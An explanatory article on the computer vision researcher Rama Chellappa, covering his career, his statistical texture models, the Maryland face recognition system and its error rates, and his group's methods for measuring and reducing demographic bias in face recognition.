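# Rama Chellappa: his work in computer vision and his views on trust in AI

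## Education, university posts and honours

Rama Chellappa is an electrical engineer at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore who has worked on computer vision since the late 1970s. He is known for his work on statistical models of images and automatic face recognition, and his views on the reliability of AI attract interest mainly because he helped build some of the systems that people now argue about. The University of Maryland, where he taught for 29 years, says he led large studies that resulted in face recognition systems now used by the US Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. In recent years he has worked on what he calls trustworthy AI, meaning systems that can withstand bias, unfamiliar data and deliberate attack. In their 2022 book *Can We Trust AI?*, he and the science journalist Eric Niiler answer the title's question with a qualified yes.

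Computer vision is the field that builds programs to extract information from images and video. To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers, and nothing in the grid marks where a face ends and the wall behind it begins. Chellappa explained the difficulty in an interview for Scientific Computing World's *Looking forward to a substitute for human vision*, a profile from his Maryland years. The program has to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from flat images, so it must reason about geometry and noisy data at once. Many of these problems are "ill-posed", meaning the image alone does not determine the answer. For example, a small object close to the camera and a large one far away can produce the same picture.

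Most computer vision now uses deep networks, which are programs with many layers that learn their numerical settings from examples. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its settings, adds up the products and applies one more simple step, such as replacing negative values with zero, before passing the result on. In training, the program processes labelled images, and an algorithm measures how far its answers are from the labels and adjusts each setting to reduce the error. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, engineers often cannot predict which inputs will make it fail.

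### From Madras to Purdue

Chellappa earned a bachelor's degree in electronics and communication engineering from the University of Madras in 1975 and a master's from the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 1977. He came to his subject through a course on statistical pattern recognition, the study of how to sort measurements into categories when the measurements are noisy and the categories overlap. In a memoir of his teachers for the newsletter of the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), he recalled that he knew little about the topic when he signed up in spring 1977, but chose the course because the lecturer, M. A. L. Thathachar, had a reputation as an outstanding teacher.

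Chellappa went to the United States for a doctorate because research in the area was further along there, and he chose Purdue University in Indiana because he considered it the leader. Its electrical engineers then included R. L. Kashyap, King-Sun Fu, Ken Fukunaga and Thomas Huang, and he sat in on the classes of all four. Fukunaga liked to derive a classifier's probability of error and the bounds on it. Fu had more or less invented the syntactic approach, which treats a pattern much like a sentence that a grammar can generate and a parser can analyse. In spring 1978 Fu also taught a course called "Artificial Intelligence", but only about a third of it dealt with AI; the rest covered statistical and syntactic pattern recognition.

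Kashyap, who gave Chellappa a research assistantship and became his doctoral supervisor, influenced him most directly. Kashyap's course on decisions under uncertainty, in Chellappa's first autumn at Purdue, covered Bayesian inference (revising the probability of a hypothesis as data come in) and estimating a model's parameters. Chellappa later called it the foundation of his thesis. Kashyap also drilled him in writing. He edited Chellappa's first position paper more than ten times and told him to buy scissors and tape so that he could cut up each draft and paste the good parts into the next.

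After finishing his master's degree at Purdue in December 1978, Chellappa moved to the University of Maryland to do a PhD in computer science with Azriel Rosenfeld, one of the founders of computer image analysis. He stayed a semester, then returned to Purdue in summer 1979 to do the PhD in electrical engineering under Kashyap. Rosenfeld kept him on as a research assistant, brought him to the Maryland laboratory during the summer and winter breaks, and served on his dissertation committee. Chellappa received the degree in 1981. His thesis, *Stochastic Models in Image Analysis and Processing*, was on statistical models of images and of the outlines of shapes.

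### Southern California and Maryland

According to his National Academies biography, Chellappa became an assistant professor at the University of Southern California in Los Angeles in 1981 and an associate professor in 1986, and he directed its Signal and Image Processing Institute from 1988 to 1990. Two pioneers, Bill Pratt and Harry Andrews, had started image processing there in the early 1970s but had since left for industry. Chellappa told Scientific Computing World that he saw room to grow into a good position. During these years he shifted from modelling image data towards recovering three-dimensional objects from images, which he thought would be more useful.

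In 1991 he moved to Maryland as professor of electrical engineering at Rosenfeld's invitation, and the two were colleagues until 2004. Chellappa also held a permanent post in the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS) and directed its Center for Automation Research. He became Minta Martin Professor of Engineering in 2005, according to the University of Maryland's *Rama Chellappa*, and chaired the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering from 2011 to 2018. In 2016 he became a Distinguished University Professor, Maryland's highest rank for tenured staff, according to Academia Europaea's *Rama Chellappa*.

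Joseph JaJa, who directed UMIACS when Scientific Computing World wrote its profile, placed Chellappa among the top three or four people in computational image processing, though he was praising his own recruit. JaJa also said Chellappa was well known in two communities that seldom talked to each other: image processing, whose researchers clean up, compress and restore pictures, and computer vision, whose researchers want to know what is in them. His prizes support this. The signal processing society of the IEEE, the large professional body for electrical engineers, gave him its technical achievement award in 2001, and the IEEE's computer society gave him its own in 2008.

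Chellappa's title of College Park Professor dates from his departure from the University of Maryland. Several pages introduce him by that title before describing his decades at the university, which wrongly suggests that it was his post there. According to the university's *Chellappa Named College Park Professor by President Pines* (2020), the appointment began on 1 July 2020, a month before he joined Johns Hopkins, and was meant to let him continue joint research with his old department. It is a non-tenured appointment, initially for five years.

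### Doctoral students

The National Academy of Engineering elected Chellappa in 2023. Purdue University's *Purdue alumnus elected to the National Academy of Engineering* (2023) quotes him thanking his family, his mentors and his doctoral students, "who patiently taught me much of what I know". Academic Tree, a crowdsourced database of supervisors and students, lists more than fifty of his doctoral students, with fewer entries after 2014.

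The earliest name on the list is B. S. Manjunath, who finished his degree at the University of Southern California in 1991. He now directs a centre for big data in science and healthcare at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his research includes methods for searching large image collections by content. According to UC Santa Barbara's *B.S. Manjunath*, he took his degree at the institute Chellappa had been directing.

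The University of Maryland itself confirms that Chellappa supervised the Maryland students. Amit Roy-Chowdhury (PhD 2002) went to the University of California, Riverside, where his group worked on wide-area camera networks and models of human behaviour in video, according to the University of Maryland's *Alumnus Amit Roy-Chowdhury Promoted* (2013). He now co-directs UC Riverside's AI institute. S. Kevin Zhou (PhD 2004) worked in Chellappa's laboratory on recognising faces in uncontrolled conditions and then turned to medical images, first at Siemens and later at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The University of Maryland's *College Park Professor Rama Chellappa and Alumnus S. Kevin Zhou* records that the National Academy of Inventors elected both men as fellows in 2020.

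Ashok Veeraraghavan (PhD 2008) turned to camera design. At Rice University in Houston, he helped develop FlatCam, a thin sensor chip with a patterned mask in place of a lens. Algorithms compute the image from the sensor's raw measurements, which do not look like a picture. The University of Maryland's *ECE Alumni Veeraraghavan, Zheng Elected IEEE Fellows* suggests uses in security, disaster relief and disposable cameras. According to the university's *ECE Announces Recipients of 2025 Distinguished Alumni Awards* (2025), he chaired his department at Rice by 2025, and Chellappa nominated him for a Maryland alumni award. Pavan Turaga (PhD 2009) directs the School of Arts, Media and Engineering at Arizona State University, where he combines machine learning and imaging with interactive media art. New India Abroad's *Three IITians recognized as University of Maryland ECE Department’s Distinguished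 Alumni* (2024) names Chellappa as his doctoral mentor.

### Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins announced his appointment in spring 2020, and he started on 1 August. He has held three separate roles there.

Chellappa's permanent post is as a Bloomberg Distinguished Professor, a rank that Johns Hopkins reserves for scholars whose work spans two or more of its schools or departments. He holds appointments in electrical and computer engineering, in the Whiting School of Engineering, and in biomedical engineering, in the School of Medicine. He also has a secondary appointment in computer science.

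He has also served as chief scientist of the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy. The institute studies how to ensure that autonomous systems, such as delivery drones and driverless cars, do what their designers intend, and how to protect them from attack. The university president's office contributed $30 million, and the engineering school runs the institute jointly with the university's Applied Physics Laboratory. LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) set out its plan in *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*. They start by admitting that nobody can currently vouch for such systems, partly because nobody can explain the learned models inside them or say in which cases they will work well and in which they will fail.

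The institute divides its work into technology, the "ecosystem" of people and machines around a system, and policy. It funded ten projects for 2020–2022. One team planned to test successive versions of a driverless system's software, since an update that fixes one fault can introduce another. Another worked on defending image recognition against physical tampering, such as a patch stuck on an object. In the ecosystem area, researchers planned to build a prototype traffic control system for low-flying drones. In policy, a group planned to test rules for autonomous vehicles in simulation before anyone adopts them. The institute's own leaders described these plans near its launch and gave no results.

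It is hard to tell how much of this programme Chellappa shaped. In 2021 Cara LaPointe and Anton Dahbura co-directed the institute, David Silberberg directed its research, and Chellappa was not among the principal investigators of the ten projects. The National Academies and the IEEE's most recent biography of him, *Trustworthy AI for Computer Vision and Medicine* (2025), list him only as affiliated with the institute. Neither gives dates for the post of chief scientist.

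His third role was administrative and temporary. Johns Hopkins announced a large investment in data science and AI, centred on a new institute, in 2023. Isaacson, Miller's advertisement for a director, *Founding Director, Data Science Institute*, gives the date as 3 August. During the search for a director, Chellappa and the engineer K. T. Ramesh, the university's senior adviser for AI, served as interim co-directors. Johns Hopkins already had separate centres in the area, such as those for language and speech processing and for engineering in healthcare. "We had a lot of suburbs," Chellappa told The Baltimore Banner in late 2023. "We didn't have a downtown." The new institute was meant to bring these centres together.

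He was still co-director in January 2024, when the planned institute was called the Data Science and Translation Institute. The university planned to hire about 110 new faculty members over five years and construct two buildings with 500,000 square feet of space. In The Daily Record's *New Johns Hopkins institute aims to make Baltimore an AI hub* (2024), Chellappa said he expected the institute to become the leading academic hub for data science and AI and to bring lasting jobs to the region. The institute he was promoting did not yet have its buildings or most of its staff. By autumn 2025, Johns Hopkins had filled nearly half of the 80 posts meant for the engineering school, and it hoped to finish the buildings by 2029.

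At some point in between, Chellappa's title changed to interim director of what was now the Data Science and AI Institute, with the computer scientist Mark Dredze as interim deputy. Dredze, who applies language analysis to public health, became permanent director after an international search. Baltimore Fishbowl gave his start date as 1 November. This was in 2025, since the Johns Hopkins Data Science and AI Institute (2025) still called Chellappa its "current interim director" on 22 October of that year. Chellappa remains affiliated with the institute.

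### Honours

The IEEE awarded Chellappa its Jack S. Kilby Signal Processing Medal in 2020 "for contributions to image and video processing, especially applications to face recognition". The IEEE Signal Processing Society's *2020 IEEE Medal & Recognition Recipients Honored Online* (2020) highlights his early statistical image models and his part in training face recognition systems to tell people apart. In 2023 his peers in the National Academy of Engineering elected him a member "for contributions to digital image analysis, automatic face recognition, and applications", according to the University of Maryland's *Three UMD Faculty Elected to National Academy of Engineering* (2023). In 2024 Optica, the optics society, gave him its Edwin H. Land Medal for work on image processing and computer vision that led to technologies which, according to the citation in Optica's *Rama Chellappa* (2024),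 "have improved the lives of many worldwide".

All three citations honour him for improving how machines analyse images. None mentions fairness or resistance to attack, so his standing as an engineer predates his work on trust and is largely independent of it.

In 2025 Chellappa received the latest of his major awards, the Azriel Rosenfeld Lifetime Achievement Award. A technical committee of the IEEE Computer Society has given it every two years since 2007 for major contributions to computer vision over a whole career. The committee publishes no individual citations. Rosenfeld had kept Chellappa on at Maryland as a student and later hired him there. Thomas Huang, whose image processing lectures Chellappa had audited at Purdue in 1978, won the award in 2011.

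## From image statistics to face recognition

### Texture as a set of weights

Chellappa first became known for his work on texture, the repeating but slightly irregular patterns of grass, sand, woven cloth and the like. No two patches of grass match pixel for pixel, so a program that sorts textures needs a description that stays much the same from one patch to the next. Chellappa used the Markov random field, a statistical model of an image in which each pixel depends directly only on its neighbours. In the lecture slides *Nine problems for statisticians in the deep learning era*, he traces such models to work by Peter Whittle, Julian Besag and other statisticians between the 1950s and the 1970s. In 1983 he and Kashyap published methods for fitting the model to a real image and for choosing which neighbours to include. In 1985 he and S. Chatterjee used the fitted model to tell textures apart.

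The model predicts each pixel as a weighted sum of its neighbours plus noise:

$$y(s) = \sum_{r \in N} \theta_r\,[\,y(s+r) + y(s-r)\,] + e(s)$$

Here y(s) is the brightness of the pixel at position s, measured relative to the patch's average. Each r is a step to a neighbour, such as one pixel to the right, and N is the list of steps that the model includes. Two neighbours on opposite sides of the pixel share one weight, θ. The noise, e(s), is the part of the brightness that can't be predicted from the neighbours. It is correlated between adjacent pixels because the brightness of each helps to predict that of the other.

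The program estimates the weights by finding the values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors over all the pixels in the patch. Because each prediction is a weighted sum, the program can find these values without trial and error by solving a set of linear equations, one for each weight.

Suppose a texture has horizontal streaks, and the fitted weights are 0.40 for the left and right neighbours and 0.05 for those above and below. At one pixel, the left and right neighbours are each 10 units brighter than average and the other two are each 10 units darker. The predicted brightness is 0.40 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 7 units above average. If the pixel is actually 9 units above average, the noise there is 2. For a texture with vertical streaks, the two weights would be swapped and the prediction would be −7. Suppose a new patch has fitted weights of 0.38 and 0.07. These are about 0.03 from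 the weights of the horizontal texture and 0.47 from those of the vertical one, so the program labels the patch horizontal. Chellappa and Chatterjee did much the same with more neighbours, and reported good accuracy on several problems with seven textures each.

If the horizontal patch in this example is turned by 90 degrees, its weights swap and the program mislabels it. Chellappa lists this sensitivity to rotation, along with sensitivity to lighting and resolution, among the reasons the approach declined after what he calls its "golden decades", the 1980s and 1990s. The models typically had fewer than 20 parameters and were hard to extend to video. Methods that learned directly to separate categories did better.

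### Two surveys of an unsolved problem

Attempts to recognise faces by computer go back to at least 1970, when Michael Kelly wrote a Stanford thesis on the subject. In 1995 Chellappa, Charles Wilson and Saad Sirohey surveyed more than 20 years of this work. Their main complaint was that nobody had compared the methods on large databases of the kind of images that police forces and businesses would use. They also found that engineers and the psychologists who study how people recognise faces made little use of each other's results. They thought the hardest task was probably recognising people in live video of a cluttered place such as an airport.

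Chellappa wrote a second survey in 2003 with Wenyi Zhao, P. Jonathon Phillips and Rosenfeld. By then the US government had run several large tests, and the best systems worked fairly well on controlled photographs but not on outdoor images. Chellappa and his coauthors considered the problems caused by changes in lighting and head angle largely unsolved, and judged machines still far behind human perception.

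### How the Maryland system compares two faces

Deep networks changed this in the 2010s. From 2014 to 2020, Chellappa's Maryland group led a team of universities in Janus, a face recognition programme funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *A Fast and Accurate System for Face Detection, Identification, and Verification* (Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting system. One of the system's main tasks is face verification, which means deciding whether two images show the same person rather than searching for one face among many.

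A first network finds the faces. The program resizes the image so that its shorter side is 512 pixels. The network then scores boxes of 12 sizes across the image on how likely each is to contain a face. A square image has 43,680 of these boxes. Where several overlap on the same face, the program keeps the one with the highest score. It can find faces as small as about eight pixels.

A second network marks landmarks such as the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The program uses them to rotate and rescale the face to a standard position, which corrects for a tilted head. This does little to correct for a head turned to the side, so the later steps have to handle that.

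Next, the system computes a feature vector, the list of numbers by which a network represents a face. Two networks do this separately, each trained to name some 58,000 people in about 5.6 million images. The names don't help when comparing people who weren't in those images, so the engineers discard the last layer, which does the naming, and keep the 512 numbers from the layer before it. A further learned step compresses them to 128. If the system has several photographs or a video of someone, it averages the vectors.

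To compare two faces, the program computes the cosine similarity of their vectors f and g:

$$s = \frac{f \cdot g}{\lVert f \rVert\,\lVert g \rVert}$$

The system multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by both vectors' lengths. For example, the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, because they point in nearly the same direction, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0 because they are at right angles. The system averages the scores from its two networks and declares a match if the average is above a chosen threshold.

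### False matches and missed matches

No threshold suits every purpose. Raising it makes the system accept fewer pairs of strangers as the same person, but also reject more genuine matches. Ranjan and colleagues measured this tradeoff on IJB-C, a public test set of 3,531 people photographed and filmed in uncontrolled conditions. It has 19,557 pairs that show the same person and about 15.6 million that show different people.

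| False match rate allowed | False matches in 15.6 million pairs | Genuine matches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 15,600 | 4.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,560 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 156 | 13.1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 16 | 30.5% |

A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 may be tolerable when a person claims an identity and the system checks it against one photograph. The same rate would produce around a thousand false matches in each search of a million photographs. Large searches therefore need very strict thresholds, at which the 2018 system missed many of the people it was supposed to find.

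The figures also become less certain as the threshold rises. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10 million, the test set allows only one or two false matches, so the result depends on very few image pairs. In his slides for statisticians, Chellappa says that systems from the Janus programme accept more than 90% of genuine matches at this rate, but he does not name the test. The group's best published figure on IJB-C in 2018 was 71%, from *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (Ranjan, Bansal and colleagues, 2018). They reached it partly by lowering the score whenever both images in a pair were poor. They also noticed that most of the worst false matches involved faces that were not white, an early sign of unequal error rates between groups.

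### Vectors of equal length

"Crystal Loss" is the group's name for a training rule it had introduced a year earlier. The cosine compares only the directions of the vectors, but the usual training method, softmax loss, also depends on their length. Softmax loss converts the network's output into a probability for each person in the training set and penalises the network when the right person's probability is low. With an easy photograph, the network can raise that probability just by making the vector longer, which doesn't help it compare faces later.

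Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa (2017), in *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification*, sorted sets of face images into three groups by the length of the vectors a network produced for them. Sharp frontal faces had long vectors, while blurred faces and those at extreme angles had short ones. Verification results were by far the worst for pairs in which both vectors were short. Training had fitted the network well to good photographs, which are common in training data, but poorly to difficult ones.

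To fix this, they give every vector the same length during training by dividing it by its own length and multiplying it by a constant, α. The network can then improve only by changing the vectors' directions, which are what the cosine compares, bringing images of the same person together and moving different people apart. Poor photographs also count as much as good ones. To test the rule on its own, the three researchers trained the same small network with and without it to read handwritten digits. Accuracy rose from 98.88% to 99.05% with the rule, which is about 15% fewer errors.

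The constant needs some care. With α = 1 a face network reached only 86% on a standard test where the group's best result was 99.78%, because a small sphere has too little room to keep thousands of people apart. If the network sets α for itself, it picks a large value and the rule loses much of its force. The authors derived a rough minimum for C people and a desired average probability p of naming the right one:

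$$\alpha_{\text{low}} = \ln \frac{p\,(C-2)}{1-p}$$

This gives about 13 for 58,000 people and a probability of 0.9. The derivation assumes far fewer people, so it is only a guide. The 2018 system used 40 for one network and 50 for the other.

### Twenty pairs of faces

Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave the group's algorithms and professional face examiners the same test. They published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) as *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. Phillips works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chellappa was a co-author, and his team ran the algorithms but did not design the study. The paper discloses that Maryland was seeking a patent on parts of the two newest algorithms, with Chellappa as a co-inventor.

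The study tested 184 people. Fifty-seven were forensic examiners, whose conclusions can serve as evidence in court, and 30 were reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to generate leads. Another 13 were "superrecognizers", people who are unusually good at recognizing faces but have no formal training. The comparison groups were 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. Everyone judged the same 20 pairs of photographs, 12 of the same person and eight of different people, on a scale from −3 (surely different people) to +3 (surely the same). Everyone except the students had three months and could use any tools available to them.

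The researchers scored each participant by the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The median was 0.93 for forensic examiners, 0.87 for reviewers, 0.83 for superrecognizers, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students. A public 2015 algorithm from another group did no better than the students. Three Maryland algorithms scored 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96, and the best was the one with fixed-length vectors. It scored higher than the median examiner but lower than 35% of the examiners.

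Combining an examiner with the algorithm worked better still. The researchers converted the algorithm's similarity score to the human scale and averaged it with one examiner's rating. The median combined score was 1.0, which means that more than half of the examiners ranked all the pairs perfectly when combined with the algorithm. Two examiners together did worse, and it took four to reach the same median. Phillips and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out when averaged. Chellappa has since argued for joint decisions of this kind.

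Twenty pairs is a very small sample, however. Comparing each of the twelve same-person pairs with each of the eight different-person pairs gives 96 comparisons, so the gap between 0.93 and 0.96 amounts to about three of them. A different choice of photographs could easily reverse the order. The researchers had also picked pairs that earlier human participants found hard and pairs that algorithms from 2006 failed on, but none for being hard for the 2017 algorithms. This probably favoured the newer algorithms over the people.

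The advantage of pairing one examiner with the algorithm, rather than with a second examiner, is statistically strong, but the calculation treats only the examiners as a sample. Other examiners would therefore probably benefit on these 20 pairs, but the result doesn't show how they would do on other faces. Eight different-person pairs are also too few to measure false match rates of 1 in 1,000, let alone 1 in a million. All the photographs came from one university and showed faces roughly from the front. The researchers asked for further tests with poor images, other viewpoints and a wider range of people.

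### Recognising people from hundreds of metres away

Since moving to Johns Hopkins, Chellappa has worked on faces that are much harder to see. Over hundreds of metres, moving air of varying temperature bends the light, which blurs and distorts a face differently in each frame. *Biometric Recognition and Identification*, a set of his slides from 2025, gives results from this work, which IARPA also supports.

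Even finding the face is difficult. In an older set of images of 100 people, a detector found 1,447 of 2,211 faces at 300 metres, 188 at 650 metres and 80 at a kilometre. His group then trained a detector, ATDetect, on real long-range images and on ordinary photographs with 16 combinations of artificial blur and distortion added. On newer data, its average precision (a score out of 100 that rewards finding faces without marking other things as faces) was 90 at 100 metres and 76 at a kilometre. It did better at 370 metres (92) than at 270 (83), so distance is only part of the difficulty. It scored lowest, 57, on images from drones. The old and new figures use different data and measures, so they do not show how much of the gain is due to the method.

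When the face is too small or hidden, the group uses the body and gait, the way a person walks. The program cuts the walker's outline out of each video frame, and a network converts the sequence of outlines into a feature vector, much as with faces. The slides describe gait as robust to changes of clothing, but the numbers in them only partly support this. On a standard indoor data set, one network identified 97% of people in their normal clothes and 85% after they had changed. These figures fell to 91% and 77% when the program had to extract the outlines itself, and to 84% and 61% with simulated air distortion as well.

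On the programme's long-range data, a newer network raised the share of genuine matches accepted by gait from 23% to 45%, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. It still misses more than half of genuine matches, so gait is most useful combined with face and body, and the group combines all three. At a conference in February 2025, the group presented one method that describes walkers by their outline and pose, and another for walkers who are partly hidden from view.

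### Accuracy in NIST's current tests

In 1995, Chellappa and his co-authors noted the lack of large independent tests, which NIST now runs continuously. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST tests them on photographs such as police mugshots and images from visa applications and border crossings. The programme, now called FRTE according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, has one track for verification and another for searches through large databases. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, searches often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so someone had to judge whether the match was correct.

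The newest search results date from August 2026. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company based in France, announced that it ranked first in most of the scenarios, including mugshot searches through 12 million identities. It also reported that its errors in searches matching border photographs with visa photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is the vendor's own account, and it gives rankings and relative gains but no error rates.

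The verification results of March 2026 cover more than 350 algorithms. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* gives the figures for one that ranked 112th at matching border photographs with each other. It missed 1.08% of genuine matches when allowed one false match per million comparisons, and the algorithms ranked above it missed fewer. The Maryland system of 2018 missed 30.5% at the same false match rate, but its test set was full of blurred video frames and faces turned away from the camera, whereas travellers at a border usually stand still and face the camera.

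## Bias, unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks

The University of Arizona's *Trustworthy AI Systems for Computer Vision and Medicine* (2025), the abstract of a talk Chellappa gave that March, names three general weaknesses of AI: bias, domain shift and adversarial attacks. The IEEE lists a talk by him with almost the same title for ICASSP 2027, its conference on signal processing. Bias here means a difference in a system's error rates between groups of people. Domain shift is a mismatch between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use. For example, a face recognition system that does well on border photographs can do badly on blurred video. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the system err. In the abstract of a 2025 lecture on biometrics, Chellappa offered methods that reduce such weaknesses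 "at least partially".

### What a feature vector reveals

A study from outside his group made bias in face analysis widely known. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two common test sets were poorly suited to revealing this gap because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. Because guessing someone's gender is a different task from recognising them, the result did not show how unequal face verification was.

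Chellappa's group began by asking what the feature vectors contain. Engineers train a recognition network only to name people and never give it labels for age or gender, but its vectors may carry that information anyway. Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, measured how much (a DCNN is a type of deep network used for images). They used mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. For feature vectors F and an attribute A, such as gender, it is

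$$I(F;A) = D_{KL}\big(P_{FA}\,\|\,P_F \otimes P_A\big)$$

P_FA describes how often each vector and each attribute value occur together. P_F ⊗ P_A describes how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. D_KL measures how far apart these two distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

With vectors of 512 numbers, nobody can work this out directly. The researchers therefore trained a second, small network, T, to score pairs of a vector and an attribute value. Some pairs are real. Others are shuffled, so that each vector comes with the attribute of a randomly chosen face. Training adjusts T to make this quantity as large as possible:

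$$V = \text{mean}_{\text{real}}\,[\,T(f,a)\,] - \ln\,\text{mean}_{\text{shuffled}}\,[\,e^{T(f,a)}\,]$$

The largest value V reaches is an estimate of the mutual information and tends to be too low. Suppose half the faces are male and the vectors reveal gender perfectly. T can then give every correct pair a score of 0 and every incorrect pair a hugely negative score. The real pairs are all correct, so their average score is 0. Half the shuffled pairs are correct by chance, so the second average is 0.5 and its logarithm is −0.69. V is therefore 0.69, the maximum for an attribute with two values. If the vectors reveal nothing about gender, real and shuffled pairs look alike and V can't rise above 0.

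Dhar and colleagues called the result "expressivity" and measured it in two networks. In the final layer of both, expressivity was highest for age, then sex, then yaw (how far the head is turned to the side). It fell for all three during training, fastest for yaw. Chellappa summed this up as "un-learning is a part of learning" in the lecture slides *Design of Unbiased, Adaptive and Robust AI Systems* (2021). The labels for age, sex and yaw came from another of the group's networks rather than from people, so that network's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

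*A Quantitative Evaluation of the Expressivity of BMI, Pose and Gender* (2025) and *AttriBE* (2026) later applied the measure to whole bodies. *AttriBE* examined three networks that recognise people by their bodies. Body mass index was the most strongly encoded attribute in the final layer, ahead of pitch (the up-and-down angle), gender and yaw. When the networks matched images across different parts of the spectrum, pitch became about as prominent as body mass index. The strong encoding of body mass index suggests that such systems may have trouble with people whose weight changes, but expressivity does not measure error rates, and a strongly encoded attribute need not cause unequal errors.

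### Removing gender and skin tone

To measure bias itself, the group compares how many genuine matches a system accepts in each group when both groups have the same false match rate, F:

$$\text{Bias}^{(F)} = \big|\,\text{TPR}_m^{(F)} - \text{TPR}_f^{(F)}\,\big|$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine matches that the system accepts, measured separately for pairs of men (m) and pairs of women (f). The same formula works for lighter and darker skin.

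Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021), in *PASS*, tried to reduce this gap by removing gender from the vectors. Their method works on vectors that an existing network has already produced, so nobody has to retrain that network. A small converter turns each vector of 512 numbers into one of 256. One classifier then tries to name the person from the new vector, while several others try to tell the person's gender. The converter's training minimises

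$$L = L_{\text{identity}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{gender}}$$

The first term is large when the vector no longer identifies the person. The second is smallest when the gender classifiers can do no better than give "man" and "woman" 50% each, and the training always uses the classifier furthest from that split. The constant λ sets the second term's weight. The program alternates between adjusting the converter and retraining the gender classifiers. Engineers call this adversarial training because the converter and the classifiers work against each other.

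The group retrains the gender classifiers one at a time, so that the others can still detect the converter's earlier encodings of gender. If all the classifiers are retrained at once, they all adapt to the converter's latest vectors and can no longer detect gender in its earlier ones. The converter can then return to its earlier encoding without penalty, and gender information shifts between encodings instead of disappearing. With the group's own network, a newly trained classifier could tell gender from the original vectors 86.7% of the time. Retraining all the classifiers together lowered this only to 86.4%, while retraining them one by one lowered it to 80.5%.

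Even the better figure is far above the 50% expected by chance. Yet the gap between men and women vanished at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, so it seems that most of the gender information can remain in the vectors without producing a measurable gap. PASS also gives only modest privacy protection, because someone who stole a database of the new vectors could still guess most people's gender.

PASS had mixed results on ArcFace, a more accurate network from other researchers. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, PASS widened the gap between men and women by about half, to 2.3 percentage points.

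The group's second method reduces bias without removing gender information. In *Distill and De-bias*, Dhar, Gleason and colleagues (2021) found that ArcFace relied on different regions of the face for men and women. The average maps of these regions had a similarity of only 0.21, where 1 means identical. To make the processing more alike, they used knowledge distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another. They first trained a "teacher" only on men, the group on which such networks usually do better. They then trained a copy of the teacher, the "student", on women, penalising it whenever its vector for a face pointed in a different direction from the teacher's. The student had never trained on the full data and recognised people less well, so they trained a third network on everyone while having it imitate the student. For skin tone, they followed the same steps but trained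 the teacher on lighter-skinned faces.

The table gives the share of genuine matches accepted on IJB-C, the public test set on which the group had measured its 2018 system.

| Method and network | False match rate | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS, the group's own network | 1 in 1,000 | Men | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| | | Women | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| Distillation, ArcFace | 1 in 100,000 | Men | 88.4% | 80.3% |
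| | | Women | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Distillation, ArcFace | 1 in 10,000 | Lighter skin | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| | | Darker skin | 88.3% | 86.8% |

Both methods nearly closed the gaps, but by making recognition worse for everyone. After PASS, the system missed 9.1% of genuine matches between women, up from 7.6%. With ArcFace, however, PASS improved the results for women at false match rates below 1 in 100,000.

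The group proposed a score for this trade-off, equal to the share of the bias removed minus the share of accuracy lost. In the table, PASS removed the whole gap, while the overall share of genuine matches accepted fell from 95.1% to 91.0%. That is a relative loss of about 4%, so PASS scores about 0.96 out of a possible 1. The score is this high only because it compares relative changes. In percentage points, the system lost 4.1 to close a gap of 2.8.

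Distillation usually reduced accuracy less than PASS did when the researchers trained both on the same data. At a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, distillation accepted 82.5% of genuine matches overall and PASS accepted 79.8%. PASS also doubled the gender gap in this comparison. The researchers then tested masking out the hair, a simpler remedy that earlier researchers had found to reduce gender bias on clean frontal photographs. On IJB-C's harder images, masking cut the share of genuine matches accepted for men to 41% and left it at 82% for women.

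Later work adds to the training data instead of changing the training method. In slides from 2025, Chellappa describes using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce extra faces for small training sets. Classifiers of gender, age and race trained on the enlarged sets became more accurate and less biased, but the gain was smaller when the original data set was large. The generators are also biased, so his group sorted the generator's internal codes into four clusters and drew the same number of faces from each. Like *Gender Shades*, these experiments deal with classifying faces, not recognising individuals.

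### Wrongful arrests and the limits of technical fixes

The research group's bias measure holds the false match rate equal across demographic groups and compares their rates of missed matches. A deployed system normally applies one threshold to everybody, so false match rates can also differ. That difference is more dangerous because a false match can lead the police to an innocent person.

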